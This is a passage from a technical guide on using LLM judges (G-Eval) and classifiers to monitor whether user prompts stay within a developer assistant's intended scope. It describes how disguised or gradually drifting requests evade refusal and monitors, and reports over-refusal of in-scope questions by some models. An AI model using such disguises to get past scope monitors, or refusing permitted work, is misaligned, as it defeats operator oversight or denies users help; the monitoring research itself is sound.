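### Estimating the score from samples

If a model doesn't return token probabilities, an operator can average the scores from 20 samples at a temperature of 1, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4. If twelve answers are 4 and eight are 3, the score is 3.6. Anthropic's interface accepts only a temperature of 1 for recent Claude models. Google Cloud tells developers to remove the temperature setting for Gemini 4, so an operator using that model can repeat the request but can't reproduce the original settings.

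The average of a sample differs somewhat from the average that the full probabilities would give. The usual measure of this error is the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of samples)

If a judge's scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the standard error with 20 samples is 0.9 / √20, or about 0.20. The estimate will be within 0.4 points of the full average about 95% of the time. When the measured score is 3.5, the full average could easily be 3.2 or 3.8, which matters if the operator's cut-off is 3.4. Five samples give a standard error of 0.40, and reducing it to 0.10 takes about 80 samples.

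Sampling also measures unlikely scores poorly. If the judge gives a 5% probability to a score of 1, there is a 36% chance that no 1 will appear in 20 samples. An operator might therefore miss that the judge gave a meaningful probability to a prompt being out of context.

Sampling each prompt twenty times is expensive, because 10,000 prompts a day become 200,000 requests. Developers using Gemini 4, or Claude through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface, can't reduce the number of requests by asking for several answers in each one.

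An operator who only wants a monthly average doesn't need 20 samples of each prompt. Suppose the budget allows 2,000 requests, average scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.2, and repeated scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.9. Scoring 100 randomly chosen prompts 20 times each gives a monthly average with a standard error of about 0.12. Scoring 2,000 randomly chosen prompts once each reduces it to about 0.03. Repeated samples are worth paying for when someone will act on an individual prompt's score.

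If you ask the judge to write down the probability of each score, the percentages it writes may not match the probabilities it uses to choose a score, because they are just more generated text. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and explicit research quality score probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked a small OpenAI model for such percentages when scoring 96,800 journal articles, and this made the scores substantially worse.

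### When "10" is two tokens

A 0–10 scale has a problem that a 1–5 scale avoids. Some models write "10" as one token, while others write it as "1" followed by "0". With the second kind, software that reads only the first token can't tell a score of 10 from a score of 1.

Suppose a judge gives a good database question a 10 with probability 0.6, a 9 with probability 0.3 and an 8 with probability 0.1. The weighted score should be 9.5. If "10" is two tokens, the software finds a probability of 0.6 on the token "1" and calculates 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.1. Dividing by 10 gives 0.41 instead of 0.95, so the question fails at a cut-off of 0.5.

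The error grows as the judge becomes more certain that a prompt deserves a 10. At full certainty the prompt would get a 1, so the average score could fall because users were keeping more closely to the intended context. An operator can check for this by running "10" through the model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, to see whether it is split. A scale from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 9 avoids the problem.

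### Probabilities after written reasoning

In Kiln, the judge reasons before scoring. Wang and colleagues found that after such reasoning, the probabilities are often concentrated on one score. They may have been spread across several scores before the judge began to write.

To include that earlier uncertainty, the calculation has to cover the different arguments that the judge might have written:

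p(s) = Σ p(r) × p(s given r)

Here *r* stands for each possible piece of reasoning, and *s* for a score. Reading the probabilities after one run gives only the last part, p(s given r), for the reasoning the judge wrote in that run.

For the question about which laptop to buy for programming, the judge's reasoning might treat a laptop as a development tool in half the runs, leading to a 5, and treat the question as a request for shopping advice in the other half, leading to a 1. In either case, nearly all the probability is on one digit by the time the judge writes the score. A single run therefore gives a weighted score close to 5 or close to 1, with hardly any spread, although the average over many runs would be 3. Repeating the whole process, including the reasoning, and averaging the results solves this problem, whereas requesting more tokens at the end of one run doesn't help.

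### Settings to fix before scoring begins

Changing any of the following settings can affect the scores even if users' prompts stay the same. The operator should choose the settings before collecting the first score and record them with the results.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Judge model | The dated version, or the exact file of an open-weight model, and the reasoning effort |
| Evaluation steps | The full text, along with the criterion and the statement of intended context |
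| Rubric | The full description of each score or band of scores |
| Scale | The lowest and highest scores, and any conversion to 0–1 |
| Temperature | The value, or a note that the provider controls it |
| Samples | The number for each prompt, and how the software combines them |
| Software | The library's version, and whether each score was weighted |

The judge model can be the hardest part to keep the same. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October, according to Google, requests for it were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a default version with no date in its name, so an operator can't tell from the name whether the model has changed. If a provider offers no dated version, the operator should at least save the date of every request and the model name in every response.

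Platforms can also ignore settings. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* warn that the platform ignores custom temperatures for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Some providers let developers set a seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* does not guarantee that the same seed will give the same output. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the seed.

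A short trial will catch most of these faults. The operator can score a plain debugging question, a letter to a landlord and the laptop question several times each, and check the tokens and probabilities as well as the final scores. If the debugging question gets a 1, the landlord letter causes an error, or every weighted score is a whole number, the software is probably faulty.

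## Writing the criterion, steps and rubric for intended context

G-Eval's scores depend heavily on the instructions the operator gives the judge. Tirupathi and colleagues published the instructions they used in GAF-Guard. These are a useful starting point because an operator could easily repeat several of their weaknesses.

### GAF-Guard's wording

The criterion is "Determine whether the actual output is relevant to the context." The judge scores from 0 to 10 in three bands: 0–2 means "out of context", 3–6 "probably in context" and 7–10 "definitely in context". The evaluation steps are, in paraphrase:

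1. Check whether the actual output can be related to the context, and whether the prompt could be part of a conversation within it. Choose one of the three categories.
2. Penalise an actual output that is out of context.
3. Permit vague language and contradicting opinions.

The "actual output" here is evidently the user's prompt, and the first step uses both names. A strong model can probably handle this, but putting the prompt in DeepEval's "input" field and calling it "the user's prompt" throughout would easily avoid the confusion.

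The third step closely matches one in DeepEval's documentation, which reads "Vague language, or contradicting OPINIONS, are OK". That step comes from an example about factual correctness, where the judge compares an answer with an expected answer. It makes sense there because a difference of opinion isn't a factual error, but a context check has no expected answer to contradict. Vague prompts do need a rule, since nobody can tell what "Can you look at this?" is about, but "permissible" doesn't specify a score. The bands 0–2 and 3–6 also appear in DeepEval's example, where they stand for "factually incorrect" and "mostly correct".

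The test in the first step is lenient. Questions about which laptop to buy for programming, or about a developer's salary, sore wrists or office chair, can all be related to software development. The context may not narrow the test much, because GAF-Guard identifies the domain of the business use and checks whether prompts relate to it, and a domain such as "software development" has no list of exclusions.

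The bands also have no "probably out of context", so a judge that considers a prompt probably out of context has to rate it as either definitely out or probably in. Eight of the eleven possible scores mean that the prompt is at least probably in context. DeepEval's default pass mark of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 5, which would split the middle band: 3 and 4 would fail while 5 and 6 would pass, although all four have the same description. Tirupathi and colleagues leave the threshold to the user and don't give the value they used.

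The criterion still did fairly well in their own test on synthetic prompts. But clear cases are easy to judge under almost any wording, and its weaknesses matter most for borderline requests.

### A better version for the developer assistant

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models keep to an assigned role. Their role descriptions are a good model for a scope statement. Each gives the assistant's main role, what it may do, what it must refuse, a standard reply to out-of-scope requests, and examples. A judge needs most of this, but not the standard reply.

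The statement for the developer assistant needs a few changes before a judge can use it. The judge can't know which languages and databases "the company uses", so the operator has to name them and keep the list up to date. The line about users should go, because the judge might try to guess from the tone who typed a prompt. The operator also has to decide the two borderline cases, the tactful reply to a code reviewer and the laptop. The revised statement might read:

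- **Tasks:** writing, explaining, debugging, testing and reviewing code; writing technical documentation. Reviewing code includes the wording of comments and replies about the code.
- **Subjects:** Python, TypeScript, PostgreSQL, Git and Docker.
- **Exclusions:** personal correspondence; legal, medical or financial advice; shopping advice, including advice on hardware.
- **Always in context:** greetings, thanks, questions about what the assistant can do, and openings such as "Can you help me?"
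- **Anything else:** out of context.

The last line is the rule for borderline cases, and it counts unlisted requests as out of context. The judge flags these requests, someone reads a few, and the operator adds a sentence wherever the statement was too narrow. This causes some false flags in the first weeks. An operator could instead count unlisted requests as in context, but gaps in the statement would then go unnoticed.

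The criterion can then be short: "Score how far the help the user asks for falls within the intended context, from 1 to 5." Four steps go with it:

1. List everything the user asks for. Ignore any story, role or format around the request.
2. For each request, find the line of the statement that applies. Go by the help the user wants, not by what the software is about.
3. Ignore whether the prompt is polite, well written or harmful.
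4. Choose a score from the rubric.

Step 1 is needed because people can disguise an out-of-context request. Lei and colleagues had a model rewrite out-of-scope questions to look in scope without changing their content. Llama-3.3 70B refused about 70% of the original English questions but only 4% of the disguised ones. Llama was answering users, not judging prompts, but a judge could make the same mistake. For example, "Write a Python string that contains a letter to my landlord" is a request for a letter. Step 2 prevents the opposite error. A developer who wants a test for a drug-dose calculator is asking for coding help, even though the prompt mentions medicine.

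| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every request is in context |
| 4 | The main request is in context, but a minor one is not |
| 3 | Requests in context and out of context carry about equal weight |
| 2 | The main request is out of context, but a minor one is in context |
| 1 | Every request is out of context |

A person can check each of these conditions against the prompt, whereas "probably in context" describes the judge's confidence. G-Eval already captures that confidence through the token probabilities, so the rubric can describe the prompt alone. A score of 3 then always means a mixed request, such as a prompt that asks for both a database fix and a letter to the landlord.

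On DeepEval's 0–10 scale, a rubric band can be a single number, so an operator could attach the five descriptions to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Leaving out 10 also avoids problems with models that write it as two tokens.

### The two versions on four prompts

The scores below are illustrative. They are what a careful reader might give by hand with each version, and no model produced them.

| Prompt | GAF-Guard's wording (0–10) | New wording (1–5) | Reason under the new wording |
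|---|---|---|---|
| Why does this database query return duplicate rows? | 10 | 5 | Debugging, on a listed subject |
| Write a letter to my landlord about the broken heating. | 0–2 | 1 | Personal correspondence |
| Help me write a tactful reply to this code reviewer. | 3–6 | 5 | Code review includes replies |
| Which laptop should I buy for programming? | 3–6 | 1 | Shopping advice |

Both versions handle the first two prompts. For the other two, GAF-Guard's wording gives no basis for choosing among scores from 3 to 6, so with a pass mark of 0.5, the laptop question could pass on one run and fail on the next. The new wording puts these two prompts at opposite ends of the scale, mainly because the operator has decided both cases. Adding the same two decisions to GAF-Guard's context field would achieve much of the same improvement.

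A few scored examples in the judge's prompt may also help. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared versions of a rubric for scoring school essays. For one set of essays, adding three examples and some background raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice (Kendall's tau) from 0.452 to 0.554. When the judge gave an overall score for how well a text followed instructions, examples raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585, a difference that could be due to chance. The four prompts above would make good examples, but the operator then couldn't use them to test the judge.

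### Changing the wording

Having a language model clarify a rubric's wording can make judge models agree more with each other without bringing them detectably closer to human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judge models from three providers. A model rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most, without using any human labels. On the SummEval summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (Kendall's tau was 0.501 before and 0.494 after). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

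They explain that the rewriting model couldn't know which reading the experts had in mind. The same would happen with the laptop. A model could make the statement clear by deciding that laptops are development tools, and every judge would then agree on an answer the operator doesn't want. Checking where two or three judges disagree is a good way to find unclear lines, but a person has to decide what those lines mean.

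Han and Kim also found a problem with negative wording. One medical criterion passed a response only if it did *not* ask follow-up questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response made up entirely of follow-up questions, it correctly explained that the response failed but then marked the criterion as met. A context criterion should therefore be worded positively, with high scores for prompts that are in context.

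An operator can check whether the judge uses the statement at all by swapping in one for a different assistant, such as one that advises tenants. The landlord letter's score should go from 1 to 5 and the database question's from 5 to 1. If the scores barely move, the judge is relying on something other than the statement. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* and found that judges often failed to change their decisions when the criterion or the response was reversed. The researchers could also predict scores to some extent from the rubric's text alone.

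More detailed wording can also shift the scores overall. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges mark answers as correct or incorrect. Wrong answers marked as correct made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a detailed one, while accuracy hardly changed. An operator who replaces GAF-Guard's wording with a longer version may therefore see more flags for the same traffic. The operator can score one batch of old prompts with both versions to see how much of a fall in the chart comes from the new wording.

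In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added generic rules to the prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5, which had to answer from supplied documents and cite them. It passed 26 of 30 cases before the change and 9 afterwards. The model wasn't a judge, but the result is a good reason to rerun a fixed set of cases after every edit to a judge's prompt, even edits that look harmless.

### A separate criterion for answers

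An operator who wants to measure output drift needs a second criterion. The judge should receive the statement, the user's prompt and the model's answer, because an answer such as "Yes, that will work" means little without the question. The criterion might be: "Score how far the help given in the answer falls within the intended context, from 1 to 5." The steps become:

1. List each kind of help that the answer gives.
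2. Compare each one with the statement, as for prompts.
3. Don't count a refusal, or an explanation of what the assistant can do, as help. Do count any advice that comes with a refusal.
4. Ignore whether the answer is correct or complete. Choose a score from the rubric.

The rubric is the same with "kind of help" in place of "request", except that an answer that gives no help at all gets a 5. These scores are again illustrative:

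| User's prompt | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord letter | Explains that it only helps with software development | 5 |
| Landlord letter | Declines, then lists what the letter should contain | 1 |
| Database query and landlord letter | Fixes the query and declines the letter | 5 |
| Database query and landlord letter | Does both | 3 |
| Database query | Fixes half of the problem and stops | 5 |
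| Database query | Fixes the query, then adds a line about asking for a pay rise | 4 |
| Database query | Declines to help | 5 |

The second row shows why step 3 mentions advice that comes with a refusal. A judge that ignored everything after "I can't help with that" would miss the advice. In the sixth row, the prompt is entirely within the intended context but the answer goes outside it, so an operator who scored only prompts would miss the problem.

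The answer in the last row should not score low, even though the assistant refused the work it is there to do, because it contains nothing out of context. If such refusals also lowered the score, a falling chart could mean either that the assistant wrote too many letters or that it refused too many database questions. It is better to check for refusals with a separate yes-or-no question: "Did the answer decline or leave out any request that is in context?"

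For that question the judge should list the requests in the prompt and look for each one in the answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares a similar method with its reverse. The judges had to decide whether an answer was fully supported by a reference text, partly supported or unsupported, and an incomplete answer counted as partly supported. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it broke the answer into claims and checked each one, but 87% when it broke the reference into claims and looked for those in the answer. The incomplete answers contained only half of the reference's answers, which suits the second method unusually well, so the gap may be smaller with real answers. The context score concerns only what the answer contains, so for that score the judge should break the answer into claims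 and check each one.

Ready-made checks exist for both jobs. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers one that flags user inputs outside a configured list of acceptable topics, such as a question about a pizza recipe sent to a shopping chatbot. DeepEval's *Misuse* describes a metric that flags answers that serve purposes outside a specialised chatbot's intended scope. Both checks are quick to set up, but a list of topics defines the intended context less well than a statement of tasks and exclusions. If "databases" is an acceptable topic, a request for a poem about databases could pass.

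### Single prompts and whole conversations

So far each prompt has stood alone, but many real prompts don't make sense that way. Suppose a developer types these in one conversation:

1. Why does this database query return duplicate rows?
2. How should I explain the fix in the code review?
3. The reviewer was rude about it. How should I reply?
4. Should I tell my manager that I can't work with him?
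5. Draft the email.
6. Make it shorter.

Nobody can score "Make it shorter" without the earlier turns. The request would be in context if "it" were a function or a page of documentation, but here "it" is an email about a colleague. A judge given only those three words would probably score them 1 in either case, because the rule treats anything unlisted as out of context. Many developers ask for shorter code, so this would regularly produce false flags.

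The subject also changes gradually. The first three requests are in context and the last three aren't, but each follows naturally from the one before. Under GAF-Guard's question, whether the prompt could be part of the conversation, all six would pass if the judge took "the conversation" to mean this one. The judge should use the earlier turns only to work out what the latest request means, and then compare that request with the statement. The steps should include this instruction explicitly.

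According to DeepEval's documentation, its single-turn version of G-Eval receives only one prompt and answer, while its conversational version receives the whole history and returns one score for all of it. Neither scores each turn individually with the earlier turns as context. An operator can get such scores from the single-turn version by pasting the earlier turns into the "input" field as background, before the latest prompt.

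Scoring each turn with its history requires the judge to read more text than scoring the conversation once. If a conversation has ten turns of 200 words each, including the answers, the judge reads 2,000 words to score it once. To score every turn with its history, the judge reads 200 words, then 400, and so on up to 2,000, for a total of 11,000. Supplying only the last few turns reduces this total and is usually enough to interpret a request like "make it shorter", but it fails when a user returns to something from much earlier.

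A single score for the six-turn conversation would be about 3, which would show that something had gone out of context but not where. Scoring each turn is therefore better for most monitoring. Scoring the whole conversation is better when a request only becomes visible across several turns. For example, a developer might ask for sample text for a test page, then change it to a letter, add a landlord's name and mention the heating. Each step looks like test data, but the result is a letter to the landlord. A judge is more likely to notice this if instructed to read the whole conversation and say what the user ended up with.

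### Bands or a yes-or-no question

Scales with many levels look more precise than they are. *ELITR-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark of questions about meetings, had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that these scores formed only three distinct groups (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10) when compared with human scores, and its own judge therefore uses only 0, 1 and 2.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. Overall, people and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10, although the best scale differed between tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for finer scales when newer models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. The typical error was equivalent to 0.44 points on a 1–7 scale when the models used scales of 0–1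 and 0–100, compared with 0.55 when they used 1–7 and −3 to 3. They rated toxicity too high on the −3 to 3 scale in particular, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral". These results don't single out one scale, but they suggest that an operator should describe every level and that there is little point in having more levels than anyone can describe.

A yes-or-no question goes furthest in this direction. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), judges checked research reports against written criteria. Their agreement with people, measured by macro F1 (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.72 to 0.76 when the only options were yes and no, and 0.53 to 0.57 when there was a middle option for partial success. Some of that gap is expected because random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common options and 0.33 with three. The rest suggests that people and judges often disagree about what deserves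 partial credit.

G-Eval can still give a fine-grained score when the question is yes-or-no. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, counting yes as 1 and no as 0 gives a weighted score of 0.7. Huynh and colleagues scored their yes-or-no questions this way. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) also combines a yes-or-no label for off-topic prompts with a score between 0 and 1, so an operator can trade false alarms against missed cases.

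The yes-or-no question "Is every request in this prompt in context?" is probably better than the five-level rubric for an operator who mainly wants to know what share of prompts is out of context. It works with the same statement and nearly the same steps, and people can label prompts with it too. Mixed prompts get a "no". The rubric is worth the extra trouble if mixed prompts are common and the operator wants to distinguish a database question that also asks for a birthday message from a prompt that only asks for a letter to the landlord.

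### One broad criterion or several narrow ones

An operator could also split the question into three: whether the task is on the list, whether the subject is on the list, and whether an exclusion applies. Separate answers would show why a prompt failed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric design, points out that a single score like G-Eval's can't support a detailed diagnosis.

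Narrow criteria don't reliably make the judge more accurate, however. Huynh and colleagues compared an overall score for how well a text followed instructions with a set of narrow yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with people's at a Kendall's tau of 0.536. For the narrow questions, the researchers compared GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers with people's. Tau was 0.464 when GPT-4o got each question in a separate request, and only 0.167 when it got them all at once, because it then tended to answer "yes" to everything. In essay scoring, narrow criteria sometimes did better, mainly where the overall rubric was complicated.

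Combining the answers can also introduce error. Suppose someone asks for tests for a program in Scratch, a children's programming language that isn't on the list. The task is on the list and no exclusion applies, so only the subject condition fails. Averaging the three answers gives 0.67, which looks mostly in context, although the prompt is out of context according to the statement. The operator would have to require all three conditions, but then errors accumulate across the questions. If the judge gets each question right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 86% of the time.

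One broad question is therefore better for scoring all the traffic. The narrow questions, each sent to the judge separately, are more useful for prompts the judge has flagged, when someone wants to know whether users are bringing new tasks, new subjects or requests the operator has ruled out.

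## How well G-Eval has detected out-of-context prompts

Nearly all the evidence that G-Eval can detect out-of-context prompts comes from one experiment, which Tirupathi and colleagues at IBM Research in Dublin ran in 2025 as part of their work on GAF-Guard. Nobody appears to have published a replication or any other test of G-Eval on this task. The G-Eval monitor was 86% accurate on synthetic prompts, which is promising, but the published figures leave out much of what an operator would need to know.

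### How GAF-Guard works

GAF-Guard divides its work among several agents, which are language models with one job each.

1. The operator describes the intended use, and a model drafts answers to a standard questionnaire about it.
2. Models use the answers to identify the domain, such as software development, and to list likely risks.
3. A person reviews the answers and the risks, and can correct them.
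4. After deployment, a drift monitor checks whether users' prompts relate to the domain. In the G-Eval version, the software adds each score to a rolling average and compares that average with a threshold the user has set. A separate model checks prompts and answers for harm and other risks.
5. If either check finds a problem, another agent notifies the user.

The review in step 3 matters for drift as well as for risk. If the model described the developer assistant's domain as "information technology", the question about which laptop to buy would count as relevant, and the mistake would affect every later score.

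It isn't clear which model scored the prompts. Tirupathi and colleagues list Granite 3.2 (8 billion parameters) for the questionnaire and the list of risks, Granite Guardian (2 billion) for detecting risks, Llama 3.2 for the drift monitor and the notifications, and "Deepseek", with no version, for "Geval Evaluation". They also used G-Eval to grade the agents' work in a separate test, so Deepseek may have been the judge only in that test, and Llama 3.2 may have scored the prompts. All these models are old as of late 2026, and a current judge would probably do better.

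### The experiment

The team wrote synthetic prompts, some within the domain of software development and some outside it, and used them to compare four methods. One was G-Eval with the lenient criterion criticised in the previous section. Two others gave a language model worked examples to imitate. One of these used fixed examples, and the other used examples generated for the use case. The fourth method, zero-shot, asked a model whether the prompt was relevant without giving it examples.

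| Measure | G-Eval | Examples generated for the use case | Fixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The table has no column for the zero-shot question because the model labeled every prompt relevant. GAF-Guard includes both of the better methods, although Tirupathi and colleagues note that the quality of generated examples can vary by domain.

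The precision and recall figures are less informative than they look. Precision normally means the share of flagged prompts that really are out of context, and recall means the share of out-of-context prompts that the monitor flags. F1 is a kind of average of the two, so it must lie between them, but for the generated examples it is lower than both. Recall also equals accuracy for every method.

Both oddities make sense if the team calculated each measure separately for relevant and irrelevant prompts, then averaged the two results, weighted by the number of prompts in each group. With this kind of averaging, recall always equals accuracy and F1 can fall outside the range between precision and recall, according to the *sklearn.metrics.recall_score* documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used software library.

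The recall of 0.86 is therefore probably not the share of out-of-context prompts that G-Eval caught. Suppose the test had 100 prompts, 60 in context and 40 out of context. Two quite different monitors would then produce exactly the published figures for G-Eval:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-context prompts caught | 36 of 40 (90%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| In-context prompts wrongly flagged | 10 of 60 (17%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
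| Averaged accuracy, precision, recall and F1 | 0.86, 0.87, 0.86, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.87, 0.86, 0.86 |

Monitor A would annoy a lot of developers, while monitor B would miss more than a quarter of the letters to landlords.

The split between relevant and out-of-context prompts also affects how good the other methods look. If 60% of the prompts were relevant, a model that called every prompt relevant would be 60% accurate without detecting any out-of-context prompts, and the 66% accuracy for fixed examples would be only six points better.

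Tirupathi and colleagues don't report the split or the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, an accuracy of 86% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and G-Eval's lead over generated examples would be only three prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error would be about two points.

It is also unclear whether the published accuracy refers to single scores or to the rolling average that GAF-Guard uses to raise an alarm. Suppose nine in-context prompts score 0.9 each and a prompt about a letter to a landlord then scores 0.1. The average of the ten is 0.82, so with a threshold of 0.5 the monitor raises no alarm. If the accuracy was measured on single scores, it doesn't describe GAF-Guard's alarms. Accuracy measured on the rolling average would depend on the order of the prompts and the number of scores averaged, and the team reports neither.

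The experiment covered only one domain. It also scored only prompts, so it provides no evidence about output drift. Real prompts are messier than synthetic ones, since people ask for two things at once or leave their meaning unstated.

The team acknowledges that GAF-Guard may not find every risk, which could be a problem if nobody reviews its output. It also has no dedicated monitors for the safeguards that an operator adds. The team tested it with a fixed set of language models and had not yet studied how well it works with others.

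A second test covered the whole workflow, using ten recorded runs, and gave a score of 0.87 for getting a customer-complaints case right three times in a row. This score measures whether the agents carry out their steps reliably and provides little evidence about whether the monitor can recognise an out-of-context prompt.

### A direct question, a classifier or a distance

The failure of the zero-shot question is surprising, because much the same approach worked very well for a team at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. The team had GPT-4o write pairs, each containing a description of a chatbot's purpose and a user's prompt. About half of the prompts were off-topic. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* compares several methods on 17,201 of these pairs. Here recall does mean the share of off-topic prompts caught.

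| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier that reads both texts together | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained classifier that reads them separately | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Zero-shot question to GPT-4o mini | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Nearest of six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Embedding distance | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

GPT-4o mini caught 99% of the off-topic prompts without any examples, so the failure in GAF-Guard seems more likely to have come from a weak model or an unlucky wording than from a problem with asking directly. The 0.97 here shouldn't be compared with G-Eval's 0.86, because the prompts were different. Many of the Singapore prompts were easy, such as a request for a Python program sent to a chatbot about healthcare policy.

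Embedding distance is the simplest of these methods. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes one embedding for the chatbot's purpose and one for the prompt, and flags the prompt if the two are too far apart. This method needs a cut-off but no training data. It missed more than half of the off-topic prompts, partly because of where the cut-off was set. A randomly chosen off-topic prompt was further from the purpose than a randomly chosen on-topic one 89% of the time, so a stricter cut-off would have caught more off-topic prompts but also wrongly flagged more on-topic ones. A more basic problem is that distance mostly reflects the subject, so a request for a poem about databases could pass, as it could with a list of topics.

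The trained classifiers are small language models that learn from labelled pairs. Operators rarely have such pairs before launch, so the Singapore team had GPT-4o write more than two million and used a small part of them. Because the classifier receives the chatbot's purpose along with the prompt, an operator can apply it to a new chatbot without retraining it. On a single Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor, the classifier that reads the texts separately handled 2,216 pairs a minute. At that rate, a day's traffic of 10,000 prompts would take under five minutes.

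The small difference in precision between the best classifier and GPT-4o mini matters more in real traffic, where most prompts are in context. If 5% of prompts were off-topic and the error rates stayed the same, about half of GPT-4o mini's flags would be wrong, compared with about one in six of the classifier's.

But the error rates probably wouldn't stay the same. The Singapore team also took harmful prompts from three other collections and paired them with unrelated chatbots, so nearly all of them should have counted as off-topic. One classifier had caught 99% of the synthetic off-topic prompts, but it caught only 74% to 83% of these. The other classifier, which was slightly worse on the synthetic test, caught 86% to 99%. Evidently, a near-perfect score on prompts from the same source as the training data is a poor guide to how well a classifier will do on other prompts, or even to which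 classifier will do better.

The agency has used its off-topic classifier internally since September 2024, usually with a probability cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6. The team recommends labelling a sample of real prompts after launch and retraining the classifier on them. It says the method suits chatbots with a well-defined job, and warns that the experiments were mainly in English and didn't cover multi-turn conversations.

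### Prompts that are harder to detect

For a developer assistant, the laptop question is harder to flag as out of context than a request for a letter to a landlord, because it resembles the prompts that belong there. Research on other methods suggests that this difference is large. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity instead of a judge. Out-of-scope text was much harder to detect when it shared the style of the in-scope text and differed only in topic or intent.

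Detecting when a conversation drifts off topic is also difficult. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) is a collection of dialogues with "distractors", turns meant to lead a chatbot away from its assigned topic. GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of only 0.72 at detecting them, even when prompted to reason first. Models trained on the dialogues did much better, but carefully written distractors could still fool them.

For OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues gave each model 21 different roles and asked it both direct and disguised questions from outside them. The direct questions came from a general-knowledge exam and had nothing to do with the role, and the disguised ones were rewritten versions of the same questions. These were the results for some closed models in 2025:

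| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Direct out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

These models were answering users, and a separate judge has an easier job because it only has to classify the prompt. The table also predates several generations of models. It is still a good reason to test a judge on disguised prompts, since GPT-5 looked excellent until Lei and colleagues included them. The first column is needed because GPT-4o mini refused most out-of-scope questions but also refused more than a third of the in-scope ones.

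In OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues told models to rewrite each question in its shortest form before responding. This raised the share of disguised questions that Microsoft's Phi-4 refused from 28% to 75%, while the share of in-scope questions it accepted fell slightly, from 95% to 91%. The result supports including an evaluation step in which the judge lists what the user is asking for, without the story around it. The rewriting instruction didn't help every model, and Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) did worse overall with it.

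Acting as a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 normally refused 99.6% of direct out-of-scope questions, but it refused only 53% right after it had answered a disguised one. An operator should therefore send each prompt to the judge as a new request, so that one bad decision can't influence the next.

### Guard models that accept a written criterion

A guard model is a language model trained to check prompts and answers, usually for harm. Some recent ones let the operator write the criterion, which makes them a close alternative to G-Eval.

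GAF-Guard checks for risks with Granite Guardian, a model prompted with a fixed template that has a space for the definition of a risk (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025, *Granite Guardian*). The model answers yes or no, and the software turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score between 0 and 1, much as G-Eval would with a yes-or-no question. To check intended context, an operator could fill the space with "The user asks for help outside the following uses", followed by the statement of intended context.

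Under the 2025 template, the model judges whether a message is "harmful" according to the definition, which is an awkward test for harmless off-topic messages such as a letter to a landlord. The model's built-in "context relevance" check is also unsuitable because it concerns fetched documents. IBM says that custom definitions "require testing" and that it has trained and tested the model only on English. The model's published benchmarks cover harm and made-up answers but include no score for off-topic prompts.

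NVIDIA's guard model Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B may suit the job better. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), the model accepts custom policies, and NVIDIA trained it partly on the CantTalkAboutThis dialogues, so it has at least learned from examples of people going off topic.

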